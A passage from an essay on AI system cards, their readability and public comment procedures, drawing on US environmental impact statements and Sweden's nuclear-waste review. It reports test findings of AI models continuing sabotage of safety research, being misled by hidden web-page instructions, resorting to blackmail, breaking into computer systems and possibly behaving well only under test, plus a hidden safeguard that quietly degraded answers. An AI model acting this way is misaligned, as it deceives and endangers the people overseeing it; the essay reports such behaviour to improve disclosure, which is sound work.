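Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or secret methods, and others on huge amounts of computing or settings that the public can't use. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a question, testers using the programming interface got a refusal and had to count the question as a failure or let the older Opus 4.8 answer it. The company Artificial Analysis recorded Opus 4.8 answering in roughly 8% of tasks. Outsiders could not independently evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

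Simula found similar practices across the industry and comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It credits Anthropic with telling readers more than OpenAI and Google do about how its models compare with others and about test questions that leaked into the training data. However, Anthropic had stopped giving some details about the leaks.

Simula also complained about a safeguard that affected customers directly. It made Fable 5 perform worse on advanced AI development, without any notice to users, so that the model would not speed up other companies' work. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the card, but the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argued that burying the disclosure there had damaged trust. The safeguard affected only about 0.03% of queries, but the reviewer expected many more users to suspect sabotage whenever an answer looked odd. Two days after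 publication, Anthropic revised the card to describe a different safeguard, which passes such requests to an Opus model and, in Anthropic's apps, shows the user a notice.

### When there is no card

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google joined other companies in committing to be open about how it assessed the risks of its models. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, saying the release was experimental. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and added more detail afterwards. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

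OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

A delay like Google's would now probably violate California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model. Google has kept publishing cards since that delay, and it added a separate report on dangerous capabilities for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. But a card published on time can still be hard to use, as Reed and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

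### People who translate the cards

Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, is the best-known of the specialists who read system cards for everyone else. He quotes and disputes a card section by section, in reviews that can be book-length. By September 2026 new cards were coming out so often that he limited his review of the next one, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, to what had changed. He assumes that readers know something about system cards, and suggests that anyone who is confused ask Fable, Opus or OpenAI's Sol. A reader who takes this advice may be asking a product to explain the evidence about its own safety. The larger weakness is that this system relies on one person's time and judgment.

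At the other extreme, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, set out to fit the most useful parts of a frontier release onto a trading card the size of a Pokémon card. They collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or two hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Companies also ran different tests, or the same test with different settings, so even someone who had read everything would find the results hard to compare.

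Free Systems' *Model Cards* has 28 trading cards for models from nine companies, and visitors can compare two models side by side. The card for GPT-6 Astra has a picture, a "CAP" score of 99, a special ability called "Beyond the Ceiling", the number of words in OpenAI's original card, and a note that Astra left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. The format is good at making people curious. But the Astra card opens with what the model can do, and a single score can't include the conditions that the blackmail headlines left out. Nobody has tested whether people understand a model's risks better after reading one of these cards.

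Indexes compare companies instead of explaining a single card. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. In the December 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) links the decline to rising commercial stakes, but the index also changed its indicators and added companies between editions, which may explain part of it. The index measures how open companies are, not how dangerous their models are. The public can learn little from IBM's high score about the models that worry people most, because IBM doesn't make the most powerful ones.

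For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so some companies may dismiss its grades, but it publishes the evidence it gave the panel, including a table of what each company's card covers. On the risk that a model might deceive people or pursue its own goals, the table cites 65 pages of Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, two pages of xAI's card for Grok 4, and nothing for DeepSeek or Alibaba.

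If a company gains credit for each topic it covers, scoring like this could encourage it to add paragraphs just to raise its score. GPT-5's documentation shows how little the extra text might help. *Silent Updates* (2026) counts GPT-5 among the best-documented systems it examined, with a 40-page card, but OpenAI didn't say in the card which dated version of the model produced the safety results. GPT-5 also has the general problem that Reuel and colleagues found, since 95% of its published results lack a basic setting.

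OpenAI got the same Safety Index letter grade as Anthropic with shorter documents, which suggests that length alone doesn't determine the grade. An index could also penalize scattered or shallow disclosure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which compares how much Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reveal about monitoring their models' written reasoning, gives only partial credit for information that appears in a research paper but not in the system card. Its scoring is loose, however, because the researchers defined only the two ends of the 1-to-5 scale and assigned the scores themselves.

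A better indicator would measure what readers can find. The organization that runs an index could give 20 people ten minutes with a card and ask them what had become worse since the last model. Adding pages that made the answer harder to find would then lower a company's score.

### Rules for the summary

The people who write summaries can avoid most of these problems themselves. These rules follow from the cases above:

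1. Put the conditions of a test in the same sentence as its result.
2. List what got worse before what improved, with figures for both.
3. If a risk rating has changed, give the old rating, the new one and the reason.
4. Tell users directly about anything that changes how the product treats them, and don't rely on the card to do it.
5. Give a page number for every claim.
6. Check the launch announcement against the summary, and the summary against the chapters.
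7. Ask a colleague to write the most alarming headline that each sentence could support. If the headline would be false, rewrite the sentence, but keep the result.

Anthropic followed the third rule in September 2026, when it gave the old misalignment rating, the new one and the reason for the change in the summary of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The seventh rule is the easiest to abuse. A company could use it to remove anything embarrassing, so someone from outside the press office should approve the changes.

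### A one-page summary of the Mythos 5 results

The draft below applies the rules to the June 2026 card. The wording is invented, but the facts come from the card, and the page numbers refer to it. Anthropic would have to fill in the part in square brackets.

| | Draft text | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Our claim | We think the risk that misbehavior by our models leads to a catastrophe is very low, but higher than it was before Claude Mythos Preview, our April model. We think the risk that this model helps someone make a new kind of chemical or biological weapon is low. It is higher than for any of our earlier models, and we are quite unsure about it. | 18, 56 |
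| What got worse | When testers gave the model work in which an AI was already sabotaging safety research, it carried on 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview. It never started the sabotage itself. | 129–130 |
| | Hidden instructions on web pages misled the model in 6.5% of attempts with our current safeguards, compared with 2.0% for Mythos Preview. New safeguards stopped every attempt in the same test, and we plan to introduce them. | 97 |
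| | In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 54% of the time, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. The difference could be chance. With the extra instructions we use on claude.ai, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96% of the time. Other companies' products may not have these instructions. | 79–80 |
| What improved | In an outside test, attackers who could try 100 times got hidden instructions past the model in 4.8% of cases, compared with 6.1% for Mythos Preview. | 91–92 |
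| What we have not tested | The British government's testers looked for sabotage of research but not for other kinds. METR's tasks were not hard enough to find the limit of the model's ability to do AI research. We can't test government use realistically enough to be sure of finding a fault that an outsider had planted. | 51, 55–56, 131 |
| What would change our decision | We would treat the model as more dangerous if it could replace the few experts who can develop new chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks entirely by itself, or double the pace of our AI progress. For misbehavior by the model itself, we would raise our rating if [test result]. | 17–18, 57 |

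The draft compares Mythos 5 with the same earlier model in every row. Anthropic's documents switch between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, which makes some results look better. Compared with Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 would drop only seven points on self-harm, from 61% to 54%, but its browser result would look much worse, because only 0.5% of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded. The table could include both models, but it would no longer fit on a page.

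The remark about chance comes from the margins of error in the card, which are 14 points for Mythos 5 and 13 for Mythos Preview. If these are 95% margins, the margin on the difference between the two models is

√(14² + 13²) = 19 points,

and the drop of 16 points is smaller than that. Anthropic's own experts also read the conversations and found Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall, so the drop belongs under "what got worse," with the caveat beside it.

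The part in square brackets is the hardest to write. For weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, Anthropic describes a level of capability at which it would treat a model as more dangerous. Its category for misaligned models in high-stakes settings already applies to Mythos 5, so that category has no higher threshold of this kind for the model to reach. Anthropic would have to decide what result would have raised the rating from "very low," and a critic could then argue about whether 14% should have been enough.

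Specialists may object that one page is too short to summarize a 316-page card. The draft leaves out model welfare, most of the test scores and the model's reckless behavior in some coding tasks, and someone has to choose what to omit. The page numbers make that choice easier to check. Anthropic should also test the page on readers before publishing it.

### Does candor get punished?

Developers may reasonably fear publishing a page that begins its results with bad news. Anthropic published the blackmail test voluntarily, in its first broad assessment of this kind, and the headlines were about Claude. The BBC reported that Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher, wrote at the time that "it's not just Claude." In June 2025 he and other researchers working with Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies a similar test. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail 96%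 of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time. OpenAI had never published a system card for GPT-4.1, so journalists had no such document to quote.

A company that looked only at May's headlines might conclude that it should test or publish less. The fall in the Transparency Index is consistent with companies reacting this way, although commercial secrecy could also explain it.

Anthropic's next system cards had longer chapters on misalignment, and it has since reported worse behavior than a blackmail attempt in an invented scenario, including models that broke into real computer systems. But Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, so being known for finding problems may help it. A company with a different image might disclose less.

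Candor can also earn trust, at least from close readers. Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be skeptical of Anthropic's risk reports. The August report contained alarming admissions and he disputed many of its arguments, but he came away with a somewhat better opinion of the company because he had not expected it to disclose so much. Two months earlier, Anthropic had lost trust over the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, even though it had disclosed the safeguard in the card. Where a company puts bad news may therefore matter as much as whether it publishes the news. This is mostly one expert's reaction, though, and someone who sees only a headline won't know how candid the card was.

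Laws that require every large developer to publish still let a developer choose tests that its model will pass. Shared tests would help more. In one example from the June card, the nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute ran the same 173 scenarios on models from several companies. If every company's summary included results from a common set like this, a journalist who found a worrying number for Claude could compare it with the results for Gemini and GPT before writing the headline.

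## Inviting public comments and answering them

Someone who disputes a sentence in a developer's summary can usually do little more than write to a support page. By contrast, for nearly 50 years, US federal agencies planning a dam or a highway had to publish their analysis in draft, let anyone criticize it, and answer the criticism in writing before making a decision. The Trump administration has removed much of this procedure since 2025, but its record is long enough to show what public comments can and can't do for a technical document.

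### How an environmental impact statement works

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they build, fund or approve anything likely to significantly affect the environment. It doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. An agency can build a dam that it expects to destroy a fishery, as long as it first discloses this in the statement.

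From 1978, regulations by the Council on Environmental Quality, an office that advises the president, set out the steps. Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, describe how they usually went. A plan for an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah went through all of them:

1. Scoping: the agency announces the plan and asks the public what it should study. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, did this in 2019.
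2. Alternatives: the agency compares the plan with other ways of meeting the same need, and with taking no action. The Board compared three routes with building no railway.
3. Draft: the agency publishes its analysis and says which option it prefers. The Board's draft came out in October 2020.
4. Comments: anyone can respond, typically for 45 days.
5. Final statement: the agency revises the draft and adds its answers to the comments. The Board's final statement, in August 2021, had more than 3,600 pages.
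6. Record of decision: after another 30 days or so, the agency announces its choice, its reasons and what it will do to limit the damage. The Board approved one of the routes that December.
7. Court review: opponents can sue. Judges don't rule on whether the project is a good idea, only on whether the agency followed the law and looked properly at the effects. Environmental groups and a Colorado county sued over the railway and won in an appeals court in 2023.

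AI developers most clearly lack the fifth step. In *Response to comments*, the Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to consider comments "both individually and collectively" and listed five possible responses. The second column below gives equivalents for an AI developer.

| An agency could | An AI developer could |
|---|---|
| Change the plan or one of the alternatives | Release the model to fewer customers, or add a safeguard |
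| Study an alternative it had not taken seriously | Assess a version without web access |
| Improve its analysis | Repeat a test with more realistic prompts |
| Correct a fact | Fix a miscounted survey answer |
| Explain why it will change nothing, citing sources or reasons | Do the same |

An agency could not simply thank people for their views. But by January 2025, according to FindLaw, the rule no longer required sources or reasons in the fifth kind of response, and agencies didn't have to respond to each comment. A developer should follow the older wording, but can still save work by grouping similar comments and answering each point once. The Department of Energy (2004) told its staff that the purpose is to make better decisions and "not massive paperwork."

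### Whether comments change decisions

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 impact statements from a 22-year period and concluded that comments had led to substantive changes in more than 60% of cases. Agencies credited comments for changes to the alternatives in 69 cases and for changes to their plans for limiting damage in 45. They seldom switched to a different preferred option.

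Ulibarri and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about 27 water and energy projects in California. They trained software to sort sentences into seven topics, such as water, habitat and climate change, and compared each draft statement with the final one. The public's comments often stressed different topics from the draft, but the final statements gave each topic about the same share of the text as the drafts had.

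The two studies measured different things. If an agency moves a power line to avoid a nesting site, it changes the decision but may change only a few sentences, which Ulibarri and colleagues' software would miss. They acknowledge that an agency could reverse a conclusion without changing how much it wrote about the topic, though they saw no such reversals in the cases they read by hand. Agencies may also have dealt with many concerns during scoping, before they wrote the draft. Stava and colleagues' method could instead overstate the public's influence, because it relies on the agencies' own explanations. An agency might credit the public for moving a power line that it had already decided to move.

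So comments probably change details fairly often and the main choice rarely. They also don't all count equally. Ulibarri and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Adam Eckerd, in which more than half of comments got only a minimal acknowledgment and organized groups were more likely than individual residents to get a real answer. The pattern is similar when agencies write regulations. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of regulations with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when someone only wanted clearer wording, and much less often when someone wanted a different policy.

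An AI developer should report changes to wording separately from changes to the decision. Otherwise it could announce that it had acted on 40% of comments when it had only changed the wording.

### Why the statements got so long

From 2013 to 2018, the average final environmental impact statement had 661 pages, and its appendices averaged another 1,042, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020). The regulations had always said that the main text should normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually complex plans. Even without the parts that the limit didn't cover, only about half of the 2018 statements had 300 pages or fewer. Statements grew by an average of 86 pages between draft and final, mostly because agencies added the public's comments and their own answers.

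Environmental impact statements were also slow to complete. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) puts the median time from the first notice to the final statement at 3.6 years in 2019 and 2.2 years in 2024.

Many people blame lawsuits for the length of environmental impact statements. When the Uinta Basin case reached the Supreme Court, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges who second-guessed agencies had caused "litigation-averse agencies" to spend more time on longer statements, as SCOTUSblog reported. This is plausible, because a judge can reject a statement for leaving out an effect but is unlikely to reject one for including too many. But the Council only lists lawsuits as a possible cause and didn't try to measure their effect. Courts have also sometimes faulted statements for being hard to understand, and *Communicating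 with Citizens* (Sullivan, Kuo and Prabhu, 1997) cites successful suits on those grounds from 1973 and 1985.

Sullivan and colleagues tested how much members of the public could learn from such a document. They gave 373 high school students in Joliet, Illinois, one of three versions of a one-page description of flood works planned for a local creek. Of the students who read the original, 70% did no better than guessing on two of the three tests, although it was written at a high school reading level. The table gives average scores for the other two versions.

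| Test | Original text with before-and-after pictures | Edited text with the same pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering basic facts | 58% | 81% |
| Picking out photographs of how the creek would look | 80% | 89% |
| Judging the environmental effects | 79% | 83% |

The editor added an overview, turned headings into questions, explained technical terms where they came up and identified places by local landmarks such as streets, with the surveyors' station numbers in parentheses. This editing cost $75, and the statement itself had cost about $1 million. Below-average readers who had the edited version also reached the researchers' pass mark of 70% on all three tests. Nobody tested the editing without the pictures, so it is unclear whether editing alone would work as well for AI risks, few of which can be photographed.

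Page limits have made environmental impact statements a little shorter. In 2023 Congress made the limits of 150 and 300 pages binding. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) found that the average impact statement on an energy project then fell from 317 to 269 pages, not counting maps, tables and appendices. About 35% still exceeded 300. The paper didn't check whether the shorter statements were clearer or whether agencies had moved material into appendices, which have no limit. An AI developer with a page limit would also be tempted to move material into appendices.

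The European Union's law on environmental assessment has instead required a non-technical summary since 1985, and since 2014 the authority that approves a project has also had to explain how it dealt with the public's comments. The law doesn't guarantee that people can understand the summary. McKie (2022), in *Improving Regulatory Efficiency with Readability*, says earlier studies found that such summaries fail their intended readers, the general public. Muspitasari, in *Public friendly vs technical presentation*, does find that summaries and conclusions help distinguish reports that suit the public from purely technical ones. Neither the American page limit nor the European summary requirement makes anyone test a document on readers, which the Joliet researchers did for very little money.

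### What is left of the American procedure

Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations* explains that the 2023 amendments also gave agencies two years to finish a statement and required them to invite comments when they announce one. But the public's right to comment on the draft came from the Council's regulations, which the Council withdrew in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the 1977 order they were based on, and the Council concluded that it might have no power to bind other agencies without that order.

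The Council on Environmental Quality took comments for 30 days on the withdrawal of its National Environmental Policy Act regulations and put the withdrawal into effect 15 days later. Some commenters called this opportunity meaningless, and the Council replied that the law hadn't required it to ask for comments at all. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports about 108,385 submissions, of which about 90,123 were form letters and about 457 were unique. The Council published its answers in January 2026 and changed nothing. The layout of those answers is still worth copying. Each group of similar comments is summarized under "Comment" and answered under "Response," so a reader can quickly find an argument and see whether the reply deals with it.

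In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for the railway. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Court held that judges must give agencies substantial deference and that the Board didn't have to consider the effects of separate projects, such as the oil wells the railway would serve.

Agencies then began replacing their own procedures. Most of the new procedures limit public comment and make publishing a draft optional, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Administration Issues New Revised Permitting Rules* reported that the Department of Agriculture said it would stop publishing drafts. The Department of the Interior requires its agencies to ask for comments only when they announce an impact statement, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Department of Interior Overhauls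 NEPA Regulations*. One exception is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rule, in eCFR's *Final environmental impact statement*, still lists the five traditional responses to comments on a draft.

Comments at the start of a review can help an agency decide what to study, but they can't replace comments on a draft, because people can't find mistakes in an analysis that nobody has written yet. Supporters of the changes told the Council that opponents of development had used NEPA to stifle important projects, and some of the delays were certainly long. If an AI developer has time for only one round of comments, it should invite them on the draft.

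### A worked example: a homework assistant

Suppose a company wants to sell schools a homework assistant based on its new model. It compares three options: letting pupils use the assistant anywhere, allowing it only in supervised lessons, and not releasing it. The last option amounts to taking no action, but it isn't necessarily the safe choice, because schools would keep using the company's older assistant.

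The company could fit the procedure into 12 weeks, most of which would overlap with its own testing.

| Week | Step | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Scoping | One page on the product and the three options, with the question "What should we test?" |
| 3–5 | Testing | A list of the suggestions and which ones it will follow |
| 6 | Draft | The draft safety case, with numbered claims |
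| 6–8 | Comments | Each comment as it arrives, unless it is private or dangerous |
| 9–10 | Answers | A table of answers, and the revised safety case |
| 11 | Check | Replies from anyone who thinks the company missed their point |
| 12 | Decision | The option it chose, its reasons and the name of the person responsible |

The central part of the draft safety case might read:

- Claim 1: The assistant is acceptably safe for pupils aged 13 to 17 to use at school and at home.
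- Claim 1.1: It very rarely gives a harmful reply when a pupil hints at self-harm. It did so in 4 of 800 test conversations, or 0.5%. Our limit is 1%. We assume that pupils will write much as our testers did.
- Claim 1.2: If a pupil is in danger, an adult will find out quickly. In our trial, the software sent the school an alert within a minute in 95% of cases. We assume that someone at the school will read it.

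In week 7 a school nurse writes: "I disagree with 1.1 and 1.2. My pupils never say 'self-harm.' They make jokes, or use slang that changes every few months. They also do their homework at ten at night, when nobody is reading alerts. And one harmful reply in 100 is too many, so the limit should be zero."

The nurse knows nothing about language models and has no access to this one, but she has found a weakness in both assumptions, much as the Cumbrian farmers knew what would happen to fenced sheep. So the company writes 250 new conversations with the help of nurses and pupils, runs them on both the new assistant and the old one, and publishes this table.

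| Comment | Answer | Change made | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14a. Pupils joke and use slang | We agree. The assistant gave harmful replies in 15 of the 250 new conversations | We have withdrawn claim 1.1 and will allow the assistant only in supervised lessons | 6% is well above our limit of 1% |
| 14b. Nobody reads alerts at night | We agree. We tested whether the software sent alerts, not whether anyone read them | Claim 1.2 now covers school hours only. We are also switching off the old assistant outside school hours | The old assistant gave harmful replies in 20 of the 250 conversations, so leaving it on would be no safer |
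| 14c. The limit should be zero | We disagree | None | No number of tests could show that the rate is zero. An assistant that refused to discuss self-harm at all might also leave a pupil without help |

The company accepted two of the nurse's points and rejected the third, and she can see why in each case. She might reply in week 11 that a limit of one in 1,000 is testable and that the company hasn't said why it chose one in 100. That would be a fair criticism, and the company would have to answer it before deciding.

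The difference between the new assistant's 15 harmful replies in 250 and the old assistant's 20 could easily be chance, so the company can't claim that the new one is safer. But if not releasing the new assistant hadn't been an option, the company might never have run the new conversations on the old one, which pupils were already using.

### A public log of corrections

People keep finding mistakes after the final version is published. American agencies could correct minor errors in a draft by attaching a list of corrections, called an errata sheet, instead of rewriting the statement. The Council found 20 errata sheets, which averaged 152 pages because agencies often included the comments and their answers. A list of corrections is useful only if people can read it quickly, so a developer should keep it separate from the comments.

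Developers already correct their documents. OpenAI added a caveat to its card for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic fixed the risk rating in its June summary. The table shows how these two changes might look in a log covering both companies.

| Document | Published version | Corrected version | Delay | Did the conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, summary | Alignment risk is "low" | Alignment risk is "very low" | 16 days | No. The chapter already had the right rating |
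| GPT-6 Astra system card, alignment section | No caveat about the absence of observed failures | The absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings | 6 days | OpenAI would have to say |

The last column is the most important for readers. A journalist who has already quoted the document needs to know whether to correct the story, and a short edit can matter more than a long one. The log should also list who found each mistake. If outsiders found most of them, the company should check its drafts more carefully, and other outsiders will have a reason to keep looking.

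The developer should keep every old version online with a date and a link to the log. It should also log mistakes that make its models look worse than they are, like the first one in the table, so that readers don't assume every correction is an embarrassment. If the developer has changed its mind because of new evidence, it should say so rather than call the change a correction.

### Where the procedure fits AI badly

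AI companies release models much faster than agencies build dams. The traditional 45 days for comments and 30 days before a decision add up to 75 days, about the length of the gap between Anthropic's April and June system cards. A developer that waited this long for every model would lose sales and delay safety improvements for its customers.

NEPA partly solves this problem by letting an agency write one broad statement for a whole program, then shorter statements that build on it for individual projects. Zapatka and Landau found that agencies rarely do this for low-carbon energy, but that the shorter statements took less time than ordinary ones, not counting the work on the broad one. An AI developer could likewise take comments once a year on the parts of its argument that stay the same from model to model, such as its thresholds and its reasons for trusting its tests. Each release would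 then need comments only on what had changed, and three weeks might be enough.

Mass comments are a harder problem. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* describes a study of about 1,000 letter-writing campaigns about 21 rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency generally responded, but the campaigns did not lead it to make substantive changes. That may be reasonable if 10,000 copies of a letter contain one argument. But the people who sent them probably thought they were voting, so a developer should explain at the start that it will weigh arguments rather than count letters. If it wants to know how many people find a risk acceptable, it should survey a random sample.

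Agencies can recognize form letters, but one person with a chatbot can now produce 100,000 letters that all look different, so a count of unique comments like the Council's 457 would mean very little. Software can help group comments by argument, as Livermore, Eidelman and Grom propose for agencies in *Computationally Assisted Regulatory Participation*. However, the software could overlook the one new argument among them, and a developer that used its own model to sort criticism of that model would invite suspicion.

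Staff could check a random sample by hand. If they read 300 of 10,000 comments that the software had marked as repetitive and found nothing new, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the share with a new argument at 1%, which could still be 100 comments. Publishing the list of arguments and giving people a week to report that theirs is missing, as in week 11 of the example, would be more reliable. Robots could submit many complaints that week too, but staff would only have to compare each one with a short list.

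The most serious difference is that nobody can make an AI developer answer comments. An agency that ignored a good objection risked losing in court, while a company that ignores one risks at most some bad publicity. California's SB 53 may offer a way around this, because it lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. Such a developer could give its promise to answer comments some legal force by writing the comment procedure into its framework. The promise would still be weaker than NEPA's requirement, since the commenters themselves couldn't sue and the company could later remove the procedure if it published the change and its reasons.

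A remedy weaker than a lawsuit has some merit. The threat of being sued made agencies answer people, but it probably also made their documents longer, and an AI developer that feared a lawsuit would have the same reason to add pages. A sensible compromise would be to have a regulator or an outside reviewer check only whether the company's answer addressed the point, without deciding who was right, and send the answer back if it didn't.

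Comments on a release also come too late for some risks, because a company's staff may use a model for months before the public hears of it. Anthropic's Model 2 may never be released. Someone who worries that such a model could sabotage the company's research needs to be able to object before staff start using it widely. If the company doesn't want to reveal that the model exists, it could still take comments on the conditions that any model must meet before internal use.

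### Who has asked for comments on AI safety

Regulators have mostly asked for comments on the rules for safety documents. In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute published draft guidelines for comment on how developers should manage the risk of people misusing their models. In January 2025 it asked for comments on a second draft, which drew on the earlier comments and covered biological and cyber risks in more detail.

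The European Union's Code of Practice, which requires the Model Reports, went through three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part, and the experts who led the work described the main changes in each new draft. Participants could see how the text had changed, but they often couldn't tell what had happened to a particular suggestion.

Among developers, OpenAI has probably come closest to a comment-and-response procedure, though for its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, rather than for a safety argument. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond in difficult cases, and compared their answers with the document. It adopted some changes and explained why it had put off or rejected others. But OpenAI chose the cases, so people couldn't raise a problem it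 hadn't thought of, and their answers concerned values more than evidence.

No leading developer appears to have published a draft safety case or system card for public comment and answered the comments before releasing the model. Anthropic revised its drafts in response to METR's reviews, but only METR could comment. Anthropic's risk reports would be a good place to try inviting public comments. They come out every few months and cover models that only staff can use, and the company wouldn't have to delay a launch while it answers.

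## Giving critics access, money and a forum

If Anthropic did invite comments on its next risk report, most people would struggle to write a useful one. The August report alone would take perhaps five hours to read. A reader might suspect that Model 2 behaves well only when it recognizes a test, but couldn't check, because the model and the test records are inside the company. And if the company answered a comment badly, no one would be required to judge the answer.

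A critic needs time (which usually means a salary), expertise, data and someone who is obliged to listen. For nearly 20 years Sweden provided much of this to opponents of a plan to bury nuclear waste.

### The Swedish repository

The Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB), which belongs to the country's nuclear power companies, plans to bury about 12,000 tonnes of waste at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. It will seal the waste in 6,000 canisters, each with a 50 mm copper shell around a cast iron insert. It will bury the canisters in rock about 470 meters down and surround them with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. Building, filling and closing the repository should take about 70 years.

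SKB's early attempts to find a site met angry protests. According to nuclear-news' *UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden's radioactive waste* (2026), the company then asked municipalities across the country whether they wanted to find out how a repository could affect them, and eight did. SKB chose Forsmark in 2009 and applied for permission in March 2011. Its safety case had about 900 pages and covered a million years. SKB had to show that the radiation would give people in the most exposed group less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm per year.

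The best-organized critics were MKG, an office that Swedish environmental groups set up in 2004 to work on nuclear waste. From 2005 it received money from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which the nuclear companies pay into, and it employed two or three people in Gothenburg. Swahn, its director, said that the state also paid the municipalities concerned, and saw the funding as a way to improve the quality of the debate.

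The critics cost very little compared with the developer. The Swedish National Debt Office's *How is nuclear waste management to be financed?* shows that the fund paid SKB about 1,218 million kronor in 2022. If three MKG employees had each cost a million kronor that year, their total cost would have been about 1/400 of that amount.

### Does copper corrode without oxygen?

The canister has to last because it is the main barrier between the waste and the groundwater. SKB chose copper partly because water without oxygen should hardly affect it. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist in Stockholm, reported an experiment in which copper seemed to corrode in such water, producing hydrogen. He and Peter Szakálos published further results in 2007.

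Both sides agree that copper can react with water, but they disagree about when the reaction stops, which happens once enough hydrogen has built up. In *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent nuclear fuel*, Strömberg, Calota and colleagues (2023), who work for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, put the hydrogen pressure needed at a billionth of normal air pressure if the reaction forms a known copper oxide. The critics' experiments suggested a thousandth of normal air pressure, which is a million times higher, so the reaction could go on much longer. The critics attributed the higher pressure to a different copper compound, which nobody has managed to isolate.

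The critics also argued that sulfide in the groundwater could pit or crack the copper, and that radiation could make it brittle. They thought the canisters might fail thousands of times sooner than SKB expected, or even sooner.

MKG could press SKB about one experiment for years. SKB had buried heated copper in clay in an underground laboratory. When it dug up a package in 2006, after about five years, the corrosion was unexpectedly high, according to MKG's *Translation into English of the Swedish Environmental Court's opinion*. MKG wanted SKB to dig up another. SKB refused at first but later did so, and in 2020 it reported the results after 20 years of exposure. The regulator found about as much corrosion as after the shorter tests, which suggested that trapped oxygen had caused most of it early on. But part of the experiment gave reasonably convincing evidence that sulfide corrosion had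 begun.

### Two public bodies disagree

SKB needed approval under two laws. The Radiation Safety Authority reviewed the application under the nuclear law, and the Land and Environment Court (2018) reviewed it under the environmental law. Both then advised the government, which made the decision. The court held hearings in 2017, including in the two municipalities where the facilities would be located. The hearings took five weeks, according to *The Swedish environmental movements won!* (2018), a press release from the anti-nuclear group FMKK.

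On January 23, 2018, the two bodies gave different advice. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Pronouncement on repository applications made to the Swedish Government* recommended approval. The regulator thought SKB had "the potential" to meet the requirements, and it would examine updated safety reports before construction, before test operation and before routine operation.

The court unanimously accepted the site, the rock, the clay and the environmental impact assessment, but not the canister. It listed five uncertainties:

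1. corrosion in oxygen-free water
2. pits caused by sulfide
3. cracks caused by sulfide
4. hydrogen making the metal brittle
5. the effect of radiation on the last three

The court said the repository was permissible only if SKB could show that it would be safe despite them.

The court and the regulator disagreed partly about timing. The court held that SKB had to prove its case before the government decided, so research planned for later didn't count, while the regulator was willing to let SKB settle details as the project proceeded. They also weighed evidence differently. The court went through what the objectors had written and said, listed the uncertainties that SKB's safety case had left out, and asked whether each could change the result. MKG thought this wider range of evidence explained the court's conclusion. It also reported that the regulator's main corrosion expert had not wanted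 to approve the application yet, but MKG was a party to the dispute.

The court ruled that SKB hadn't dealt with the critics' objections well enough to support its conclusion, but it didn't rule that the critics were right about copper.

### What followed

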